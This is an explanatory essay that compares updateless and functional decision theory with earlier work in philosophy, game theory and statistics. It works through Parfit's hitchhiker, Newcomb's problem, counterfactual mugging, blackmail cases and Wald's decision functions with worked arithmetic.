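# Precedents for updateless and functional decision theory in philosophy, game theory and economics

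## When does the best plan recommend an act that looks wrong at the time?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of it concerns single acts, where the agent picks the best option available at the time. This procedure can run into difficulty because the best plan can include a step that the agent will see no reason to take when the time comes. A smaller literature in philosophy, economics, game theory and, more recently, AI safety studies such cases. Under updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), which both come from the AI safety literature, the agent should take the step anyway.

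The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the loss from dying at the equivalent of $1,000,000. The best plan in the desert is to pay on arrival. Once the agent is in the city, nothing she does can undo the ride, so paying only costs her money.

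The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tells a milder story. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and that he promises a passing stranger a great but unspecified reward for driving him home. He supposes that he is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he would break the promise once he was home. The stranger knows this too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that he could not simply decide there and then to keep his word, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Later retellings raised the stakes. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, quotes a version in which the traveller is running out of water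 and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies facial expressions.

### The hitchhiker's arithmetic

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and *x* is whatever the agent has observed so far. We measure utility in dollars and assign 0 to death in the desert, 1,000,000 to a free ride and 999,000 to a ride followed by payment. Once in the city, an agent compares 999,000 for paying with 1,000,000 for not paying, and keeps her money.

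When the agent arrives, she updates by replacing her old probability for each claim with her old probability for that claim given what she has just observed. The outcome in which the driver leaves her in the desert now has probability zero, so it contributes nothing to the sum for either act in that comparison.

The same choice looks different from the ex ante standpoint, before the agent has observed anything. From there she compares policies, which are rules that fix an act for every observation she might make. The hitchhiker has only two policies, paying and refusing, because she has a choice to make only if she reaches the city. If her policy is to pay, she gets the ride 99 times in 100, for an expected value of 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010. If her policy is to refuse, she gets it only when the driver misreads her, for an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Paying would still be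 the better policy with a much less accurate driver. At these stakes, if the driver reads honest and dishonest passengers equally well, her accuracy only has to exceed about 50.03%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two ways to write down such a problem. The extensive form is a tree of successive moves. The hitchhiker's tree starts with the driver reading her face; one branch ends in the desert, and the other leads to a fork in the city, where she either pays or doesn't. The normal form is a table with a row for each policy and a column for each way the world might be, in this case whether the driver reads her correctly. Someone who looks only forward from the fork prefers not to pay, but someone who compares the rows of the table prefers to pay.

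An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, she still prefers to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. The hitchhiker who updates and then maximizes expected utility is not. This is a little surprising, because updating and maximizing are supposed to be what keeps an agent consistent over time. The economist Peter Hammond argued, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, that only an agent who does both can always plan to follow whichever path through a tree looks best at the outset. For ordinary trees the reason is easy to see. The ex ante value of a policy is a sum over possible observations:

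value of policy = Σ P(x) × (expected utility of the act chosen after x)

If the probabilities P(x) are the same under every policy, maximizing the sum means maximizing each term, so the best policy is to choose the best act after each observation. In the hitchhiker's case, the probabilities depend on the policy because the driver predicts what she would do in the city. Her chance of getting there and facing the choice is 0.99 if she would pay and 0.01 if she would not.

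### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

The two dominant theories of rational choice in philosophy calculate expected utility differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, so an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act causes, so she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays the driver in the hitchhiker case. Once the CDT agent is in the city, paying would cause only the loss of $1,000. The EDT agent already knows that she is in the city, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. The driver therefore almost always leaves both of them behind.

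EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if the prediction was that she would take only B, and nothing if the prediction was that she would take both. The EDT agent takes only B, because B is then probably full and her expected return is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, whereas her expected return given that she takes both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The CDT agent takes both, because her choice has no effect on what is in B and taking A adds $1,000 whether B is full or empty.

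In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the dilemma the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines to take the thousand.

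| | Predictor expected one-boxing, or partner cooperates | Predictor expected two-boxing, or partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand (one-box, cooperate) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the thousand (two-box, defect) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis argues that a predictor could work by building a replica of the agent and watching what it does, and that a fellow prisoner is a kind of replica, though often a poor one. He allows that a replica could also be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The problem doesn't require the prediction to come before the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no effect on the prediction.

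Whether CDT and EDT agree about the dilemma depends on how alike the prisoners are. In the ordinary version, the agent's choice is almost no evidence of her partner's, and both theories recommend defecting. In the twin version, which Lewis credits to Nozick, the prisoners reason in the same way and know it. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin will too. The CDT agent still defects because her choice does not cause her twin's, so two CDT twins get $1,000 each when they could have had $1 million each. Even a slight likeness can be enough for the theories to disagree. Lewis calculates that they do so once the agent's estimate of how reliably one choice predicts the other exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005.

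EDT loses its advantage in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are now see-through, and the predictor has filled B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave A behind. Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. CDT recommends taking both, for the same reason as before. EDT recommends the same, because the agent can see the million and no act of hers could be bad news about it. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher's work of 2006, but Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds a variant in a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, first published in 1978. In that variant, the subject opens the opaque box and learns what is in it before deciding whether to take the thousand. Greene also points out that Parfit and others apply the word "transparent" to an agent whose intentions can be read, and not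 to boxes.

With two possible observations and two acts after each, the agent has four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the policies have the following ex ante values.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A | Take A | $990,010 |
| Leave A | Leave A | $990,000 |
| Take A | Take A | $11,000 |
| Take A | Leave A | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents both follow the policy in the third row. The best policy differs from it only in what the agent does on seeing a full box B, when taking A looks like free money. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's, and the payoffs support this. For an agent who takes A whenever B is empty, the three possible payoffs are $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Each is $1,000 more than the corresponding payoff in the hitchhiker's problem, and adding the same amount to every outcome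 doesn't change any decision. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that many people nevertheless want to pay the driver but take both boxes.

### Bind, accept or follow through

One response is to bind oneself beforehand. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he foresees that hearing them will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of planner "sophisticated" because he works out what he will later choose and plans around it. The sirens change what Ulysses wants, whereas the hitchhiker wants the same things throughout and only learns that she has arrived. But binding herself beforehand would work equally well for her. A CDT agent would also bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because binding herself then would cause the box to be full.

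People can also bind themselves psychologically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise on which a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, although taking one box remains irrational. Parfit reaches a similar verdict about the driver stranded in the desert. Under the theory that each person should make his own life go as well as possible, the driver should make himself trustworthy if he can, but paying his rescuer later is still irrational.

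Other philosophers accept the loss. Two-boxers face the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that they "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". By the time they chose, there was no million to take. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis did not expect this to convert anyone and called the result a standoff. Greene observes that evidential decision theorists, who one-box in the standard problem, face the same taunt because they end up as poor as causal decision theorists in the transparent version.

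Another view is that carrying out the best plan is rational whether or not anything binds the agent to it. On this view, the hitchhiker pays in the city, and the agent who sees two full boxes leaves the thousand where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. The agent could then do without commitment devices, which take foresight and may cost money. This group of theories includes UDT and FDT, as well as the philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximization (1986) and Edward McClennen's resolute choice (1990). Greene counts the last two among the "success-first" theories that tie rationality more closely to how well the agent ends up doing.

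Those dates are the source of the dispute. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017 as "an entirely new decision theory". They named forerunners, including Gauthier and Dai but not McClennen, and described their own contribution as a single rule that handles every such problem without special adjustments. The question is whether the AI safety literature independently rediscovered, in a new vocabulary, something that philosophers, game theorists and economists already had. A theory of this kind needs both a reason to evaluate whole policies and an account of why a predictor's guess or a twin's choice should count as varying with the agent's decision. The older work might contain only one of these.

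## What do updateless and functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Wei Dai published the first version of UDT in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. His post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. An AI's programmers can ask what it should output for every input it might receive, and they also have to allow for other programs that contain copies of it or try to predict it. Dai treats the agent as a program running inside a larger program, which also contains its copies and predictors.

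### UDT1, step by step

The agent has its own source code, S, and an input, X, a string of bits that records all its memories and everything it has sensed. It has to return an output string, Y. Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string, Z.

If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with that input receives Y and carries on from there. S's output also has logical consequences. Suppose a program calls a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S for the same input. Then S′ also returns Y on X, even though no signal passes between them. A predictor who works out what the agent would do is running something like S′.

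Dai then treats the physical universe as a program with S embedded in it. The agent may not know which program that is, so it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3, …, which later discussions call world programs. Each program Pi has an execution history Ei, which is a record of what happens when the program runs. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each list of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, U reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

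Usually the agent can't work out exactly how each program would run. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each list of histories would be under each output. He left open how this subroutine would work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement, writes M(X, Y, E) for the probability that the histories in E would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The agent then returns

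Y* = argmax over Y of Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over every list E and "argmax" picks out the Y that makes the sum largest. Dai later named this version UDT1.

An agent that updates would first rule out every world in which it does not receive X. The UDT1 agent keeps every world at its original weight and uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. It can ignore world programs that never call S on X and contain nothing that depends on what S would return for X, because these run the same way whatever Y is. But a program that contains a *prediction* of S on X still counts, even if S never receives X in it.

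An agent like this can still learn from experience. Dai imagines an urn with five red and five white balls. S receives the colours drawn so far and outputs a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. S chooses the outputs that maximize its average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn. After one red ball, the best output is 4/9, the same as for an agent who updates. S never receives the history "red" in orders that start with a white ball, so those orders don't affect the best output for that history.

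### Counterfactual mugging

UDT1 comes apart from ordinary updating in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she is asking for the money. The world program looks roughly like this:

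```
if coin = tails and S("tails") = pay:            balance falls by 100
if coin = heads and Predict(S, "tails") = pay:   balance rises by 10,000
```

S runs on the input "tails" only when the coin lands tails, but its output on that input also appears in the second line, inside the prediction. With a perfect predictor, the ex ante value of paying is

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the value of refusing is zero, so the UDT1 agent pays. Dai's own program has heads and tails the other way round and gives the agent $100 to start with, which leaves the difference of $4,950 unchanged. The predictor doesn't have to be very good, either. Paying is the better output as long as it raises the probability that she predicts payment by more than one percentage point, because one per cent of $10,000 is the $100 at stake.

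CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, because they have updated on seeing tails and so give the $10,000 probability zero. Their refusal is easier to sympathize with here than in Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker who pays has already had her ride, whereas someone who pays after tails knows she will get nothing, since she could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

### The repair of 2010

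UDT1 finds the best output for the input it has received, rather than choosing a policy. Dai had assumed that choosing separately for each input would produce the best policy, because the agent takes account of the logical connections between its copies. In February 2010 he described a game in which it apparently doesn't.

Two copies of an agent are in separate rooms. One receives the input 1, the other receives the input 2, and each must choose A or B without communicating. Together they earn $20 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The copy with input 1 knows that the other copy runs the same source code, but it can't infer from this what the code returns on a different input. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose A or B, then A and B look equally good to it. The other copy is in the same position, and if both break the tie by choosing A, they earn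 nothing.

A UDT1 agent could win this game if its mathematical intuition happened to contain the belief that S returns A on 1 and B on 2. The opposite belief would work just as well, and UDT1 gives no reason to hold either. A programmer who wrote in one of these beliefs would be solving the game for the agent.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then look up its own input. In the notation of McAllister, the rule is

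f* = argmax over f of Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f*(X)

Here f is a policy, and the agent searches over all the policies it might be implementing, for all it knows. E is again a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is its utility. M(f, E) is the probability that those histories would occur if the algorithm implemented f. The agent first finds the best policy, f*, without using X, the input that has actually arrived. It then returns f*(X), the output that f* assigns to X.

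The game with two rooms has four policies. Two give the same output on both inputs and earn nothing, and the other two earn $20. Both copies do the same calculation before either uses its input. If they also share a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, both choose the policy "A on 1, B on 2", and each follows the part for its own input.

Stated this way, policy selection needs very little computer science. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, argues that UDT amounts to choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility under the prior, while allowing that others may be able to see the strategy before the agent carries it out. AlephNeil drew the problems as game trees containing "telepathic robots", which respond mechanically to the player's strategy, and worried that a fairly simple lesson was getting lost in "AI-noise".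 One reader thought the analysis belonged in a philosophy or game theory journal if it was new. Dai himself had started with an account of how programs depend on one another, and added the choice of whole policies later to fix a bug.

### Timeless decision theory and the rule of FDT

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) stands between UDT and FDT. He summarized it in August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a response to Dai's post. A TDT agent chooses as though she controlled the output of the computation she implements, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky compares this to two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on one knows what the other shows, although neither affects the other. He represents this connection on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, by adding a node for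 the answer and drawing arrows from it to both displays. The agent compares her options by changing the node for her own computation's output and following the arrows from there. This is more explicit than Dai's mathematical intuition, but Yudkowsky's formula still conditions on what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. Taken at face value, it implies that she would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because she knows that the coin did not land heads. Yudkowsky allowed that UDT might have solved a problem that TDT had left open.

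FDT keeps the graph but drops the conditioning. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call the relation between the two calculators subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Coincidence doesn't count. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator shows, what she writes depends on its output both causally and subjunctively.

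Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and a is an act. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that stands for her own output, and she can reason about it before she knows its value.

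In the same notation, a CDT agent chooses the act a that maximizes E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]. She conditions on what she has seen and intervenes on her physical act. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. Her observation only determines which output she intervenes on, since the output for each observation is a separate variable.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows what this does. An FDT agent who sees two full boxes intervenes on the variable for her output on seeing a full box B. The prediction depends on that variable, so her calculation includes the cases in which box B is empty. Let q be the probability that she would take A if she saw box B empty. The two options are then worth

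- leaving A behind: $990,000 + q × $10
- taking A as well: $10,010 + q × $990

Leaving A is better for any q between 0 and 1. When q is 1, the values are $990,010 and $11,000, the same as for the corresponding whole policies. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this reasoning is odd. An agent following FDT can see the million dollars but treats this as irrelevant and considers what the box would contain under different assumptions about what FDT recommends. All but one of these assumptions must be logically false, because a fixed function has only one output for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such assumptions.

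A graph of subjunctive dependence must also leave out some correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor then writes to her that he has sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: either the house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. The EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. The FDT agent refuses, because her decision affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. If the probability of termites is p, a policy of paying costs her an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average.

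As printed, FDT's rule selects an act for one observation, which makes it look more like UDT1 than UDT1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in two footnotes that they prefer a version in which the agent selects a policy and then applies it to what she observes. They wrote about acts to make the paper easier to follow, and they thought the difference mattered only in some dilemmas with several agents. The transparent boxes show why the two versions often agree. Leaving A is the best response to a full box whatever the agent would do with an empty one, so she can choose the two acts separately. But in Dai's game with two rooms, the outputs on inputs 1 and 2 are separate variables and the best value for each depends on the other, so the printed rule faces the same difficulty as UDT1. A comparison with older theories of planning should therefore use the policy version.

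### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take a blackmail example from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

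CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them. The FDT agent refuses because it reasons that if its decision function returned "refuse" in response to such a letter, the blackmailer would have predicted this and almost certainly left the agent alone.

The blackmailer could make a mistake, however. Suppose that she wrongly identifies an agent who would refuse as one who would pay with probability ε, and that she always blackmails agents who really would pay. The expected losses are

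- pay: $1,000
- refuse: ε × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy as long as ε is below $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and the agent refuses. They then write that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because the expected loss would be only $110 and she should still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, for which the expected loss is $1,100 and paying is better. So the theory doesn't tell an agent to refuse every threat.

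Below the threshold, the agent refuses even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She will then certainly lose $1,000,000 that she could have kept by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence because agents who decide this way do better on average, though some philosophers regard it as a reason to reject the theory.

### No earlier moment of planning

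An agent who follows UDT or FDT does not need to have thought about blackmail in advance and resolved never to pay. She calculates f* without using X, so with enough computing power she gets the same answer a year before X arrives or a minute afterwards. She therefore does not need commitment devices, which Yudkowsky described in his *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* as a second-best solution that uses up resources.

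The ex ante standpoint in these theories is therefore a way of weighting outcomes, and the agent need never have been in that position. Programmers could first switch on an AI after the coin in counterfactual mugging had landed tails. The AI would never have been uncertain about the coin, but if it followed UDT1.1 with a prior that gave heads and tails equal weight, it would still hand over the $100. In this respect the theory goes further than advice to keep one's resolutions, because it applies even to an agent that has made no resolution.

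### Which prior?

If the probabilities needn't be ones that the agent has ever held, it's unclear where she should get them. The answer can change what she does. Let t be the prior probability of tails in counterfactual mugging. Paying is the better policy if

−$100 × t + $10,000 × (1 − t) > 0

which holds when t is below about 99.01%. An agent whose prior includes the result of the toss has t = 1 and refuses. Everyone can agree that a fair coin should get 50%, but it is harder to say what a prior should contain about mathematics. Suppose the predictor doesn't toss a coin and instead looks at whether some distant digit of pi is even. The agent may not know the answer, but it was never a matter of chance, and a prior that included enough arithmetic would already settle it. UDT has her pay under some priors and refuse under others, and its supporters have not agreed on how much mathematics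 the prior should include.

Proposals differ on where the prior should come from. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests imagining that the AI's creator had unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every input, and that the AI looks up its input in the table. This solves counterfactual mugging by the creator's expected utility when the code was written, so the prior again belongs to a definite earlier time, though in the creator's life rather than the agent's. Dai's formulation makes the weights on different world programs part of the agent's preferences. As a default, he proposes that the agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, in case they all physically exist. A weight then measures how much the agent cares about a world, and it isn't obvious that one set of weights could be more correct than another.

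A fixed prior also causes trouble when it is a bad one. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong overview that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, explains that UDT works well in clearly defined problems with high prior probability, but that in some senses it does not learn. The "open-minded" variants let the probabilities change in some respects without updating fully on the evidence. In related work, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep its own properties over time, and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT.

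In 2026, Demski also made a case for updatelessness aimed at people who don't see its appeal. He rejects the idea of reconciling the theories by treating them as answers to different questions, with UDT finding the best policy while CDT and EDT find the best act. He treats a decision problem as a set-up for testing how well any decision procedure does. The set-up should be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs it gives the procedure match what happens when the procedure runs. A predictor in the set-up may still check what the procedure *would* do after an observation that never occurs, as the predictor with the transparent boxes does. If we judge procedures by their average payoff in problems of this kind, the best one pays in counterfactual mugging and leaves the thousand dollars when both boxes are full.

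Demski also considers a stricter calibration condition, under which predictors may imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary. This condition favours theories that update. An agent who might be inside the predictor's imagination has an ordinary reason to hand over the money, because doing so could bring about the $10,000 payment in the real world. Demski prefers the looser condition because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could be persuaded that the two are equally general. A defender of updating could therefore resist his argument by disputing his choice of condition.

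His other argument is that good advice should not set an agent's decisions against one another, because he regards an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose. A CDT agent who would pay to bind herself before the coin toss, and would then try to escape after tails, makes decisions that work against each other. But Demski allows that someone might care only about how things go in the world that turns out to be real, and so treat the result of the toss as bearing on what she values. She could refuse to pay the $100 without any conflict between her decisions.

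Demski acknowledges that updatelessness has a drawback. CDT and EDT agents can work from their current beliefs, though CDT also needs information about causes. A UDT agent also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. For any calibrated problem there is a prior with which UDT does as well as possible, but no single version of UDT is best for all calibrated problems.

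## Did game theory and statistics already treat the whole strategy as the thing chosen?

UDT1.1 has the agent search over complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Game theorists call such a mapping a strategy, and strategies were already central to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on games. By having players choose strategies instead of moves, the two could treat a game of any length as a single choice by each player.

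### From a tree to a table

The reduction starts from the extensive form, which represents the game as a tree. A player's decision points in the tree fall into information sets, groups of points she can't tell apart. In a card game, all the positions in which she holds the same hand and has heard the same bids belong to one information set, whatever the other players hold. A strategy fixes one act for each of her information sets, including those she doesn't expect to reach. If she has ten information sets and two acts at each, she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies.

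Once every player has a strategy, only chance affects how the game goes. For each combination of strategies, we multiply the payoff at each end of the game tree by the probability of reaching it, then enter the sum in a table called the normal form. Each player now makes a single move, choosing a strategy without knowing the others' choices, and an assistant could play the rest of the game from her written instructions.

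These averages make sense only if utilities measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore measured utility with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75.

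*The normal form is not sufficient* (2001) describes the traditional defence of reducing a game to its normal form, which the game theorist Roger Myerson attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The defence is that we can assume, without loss of generality, that the players make their plans simultaneously and independently at the start of the game. A predictor violates this independence assumption because it responds to a player's strategy, including parts the player may never carry out, whereas the other players in an ordinary game tree respond to the moves they see.

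Choosing among whole strategies doesn't by itself favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who writes the problem as a table has to decide whether the prediction stays the same when the agent's strategy changes. If it does, the table favours taking both boxes, as CDT recommends.

### Wald's decision functions

The statistician Abraham Wald applied the same idea to data in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He considers an inspector who has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods when checking every item would cost too much. She wants to accept the batch if the proportion of defective items is below some threshold, but she doesn't know the proportion. For any results she might have so far, a decision function tells her whether to check more items, and which ones, or to stop and accept or reject the batch. It may depend only on the items she has already checked. Wald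 states the general problem as choosing one such function for the whole experiment.

Wald judges a decision function by its risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of sampling. The expectation covers every possible sample, so the risk depends partly on how the function treats samples that are never drawn. In one of his examples, a statistician takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and has to decide whether its unknown mean is below zero. She could use their average or their median. If the true mean is 0.5, his formulas imply that she will wrongly put it below zero 6.7% of the time with the average and 11.0% of the time with the median. Wald calls the rule based on the average "uniformly better" because its risk is lower whenever a mistake would matter and never higher.

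If the statistician has prior probabilities for the possible distributions, she can average the risk over them and choose the function with the lowest average. Wald calls that function a Bayes solution. The method has the same form as UDT1.1, which also uses a prior to search for the best mapping from data to acts. Wald thought statisticians often had no such prior, and for those cases he considered the function with the smallest worst-case risk. He also showed that the decision problem can be treated as a two-person game of the kind von Neumann studied.

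Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, notes that Wald's definition covers every mapping from data to decisions, including those that involve no inference about the state of the world. A UDT agent can similarly look up the best output for its input without first working out what the input is evidence for. However, the inspector's decision function can affect which goods she checks but not whether they are defective.

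### Why one decision-maker can choose act by act

In Wald's simplest Bayes solution, the statistician has two hypotheses, takes a sample of fixed size, and loses 1 if she accepts the wrong hypothesis. The best decision function accepts whichever hypothesis is more probable given the sample. A statistician who knew nothing about decision functions could reach the same decision by updating on the sample and accepting the more probable hypothesis.

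The same agreement holds in ordinary decision trees, and a short derivation shows what it depends on. Let s be the state of the world, x the observation and f the policy, and let U(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. The ex ante value of the policy is

V(f) = Σₓ Σₛ P(s, x) × U(f(x), s)

Since P(s, x) = P(x) × P(s | x), we can rewrite this as

V(f) = Σₓ P(x) × [ Σₛ P(s | x) × U(f(x), s) ]

The term in square brackets is the expected utility, after updating on x, of the act that f assigns to x. It does not depend on any other part of the policy, so the agent can maximize each term separately.

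Suppose the inspector thinks a batch is equally likely to be good or bad. One item in ten is defective in a good batch, and six in ten are defective in a bad one. She checks one item and has four policies to choose from.

| If the item is sound | If the item is defective | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | 25% |
| Accept | Accept | 50% |
| Reject | Reject | 50% |
| Reject | Accept | 75% |

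An inspector who waits for the result ends up following the policy in the top row. If the item is sound, the chance that the batch is bad is 0.20/0.65, or about 31%, so she accepts the batch. If the item is defective, the chance that the batch is good is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%, so she rejects it. With ten possible results, she would still compare accepting and rejecting only once, while someone choosing a whole policy would have to rank 1,024 policies.

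Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, says that updating is relatively simple under expected utility because the decision-maker can forget about events that might have happened but didn't, and still follow her original plan.

The result has an exception for observations with probability zero. If P(x) = 0, what a policy prescribes after x doesn't affect its value, so a best policy might prescribe a terrible act after x.

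### Where the decomposition fails

The derivation assumes that an act's payoff depends only on the act and the state of the world. This is false when someone predicts the policy. In counterfactual mugging, the term for heads depends on f(tails), the act the policy prescribes after tails. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the policy changes the probability P(x). In Dai's game with two rooms, the payoff depends on both outputs together.

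The decomposition also fails if the agent can reach the same information set twice without knowing it, as in the absent-minded driver problem. Her policy has to give the same instruction both times. If the instruction is to carry on with probability q, she carries on twice with probability q², so the policy's value is no longer a sum in which each term depends on one independent choice. Game theorists usually exclude such cases by assuming perfect recall, which means a player never forgets what she knew or did. A predictor can recreate the problem by running an exact copy of the agent, because the agent then can't tell whether she is the original or the copy.

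Agents who don't maximize expected utility can lose the decomposition even when nobody predicts or forgets anything. In an example from Wakker, a fair coin determines which of two choices an agent will face. She values policies by rank-dependent utility, a formula that adjusts the weights of probabilities and can give extra weight to certainty. With the parameters he uses, her policies have these values:

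| After heads | If she would take a 50% chance of $100 after tails | If she would take a sure $40 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| 50% chance of $100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| A sure $40 | 23.9 | 25.7 |

If this agent maximized expected utility, the difference between any two rows would be the same in both columns. She does not, and her best policy is to gamble after either result. Now suppose that the coin has landed heads and the chance of $112 is no longer available. Whether she should take the chance of $100 or the sure $40 depends on what she would have done after tails, a choice she no longer faces. The chance of $100 is better if she would have gambled and worse if she would have taken the sure money.

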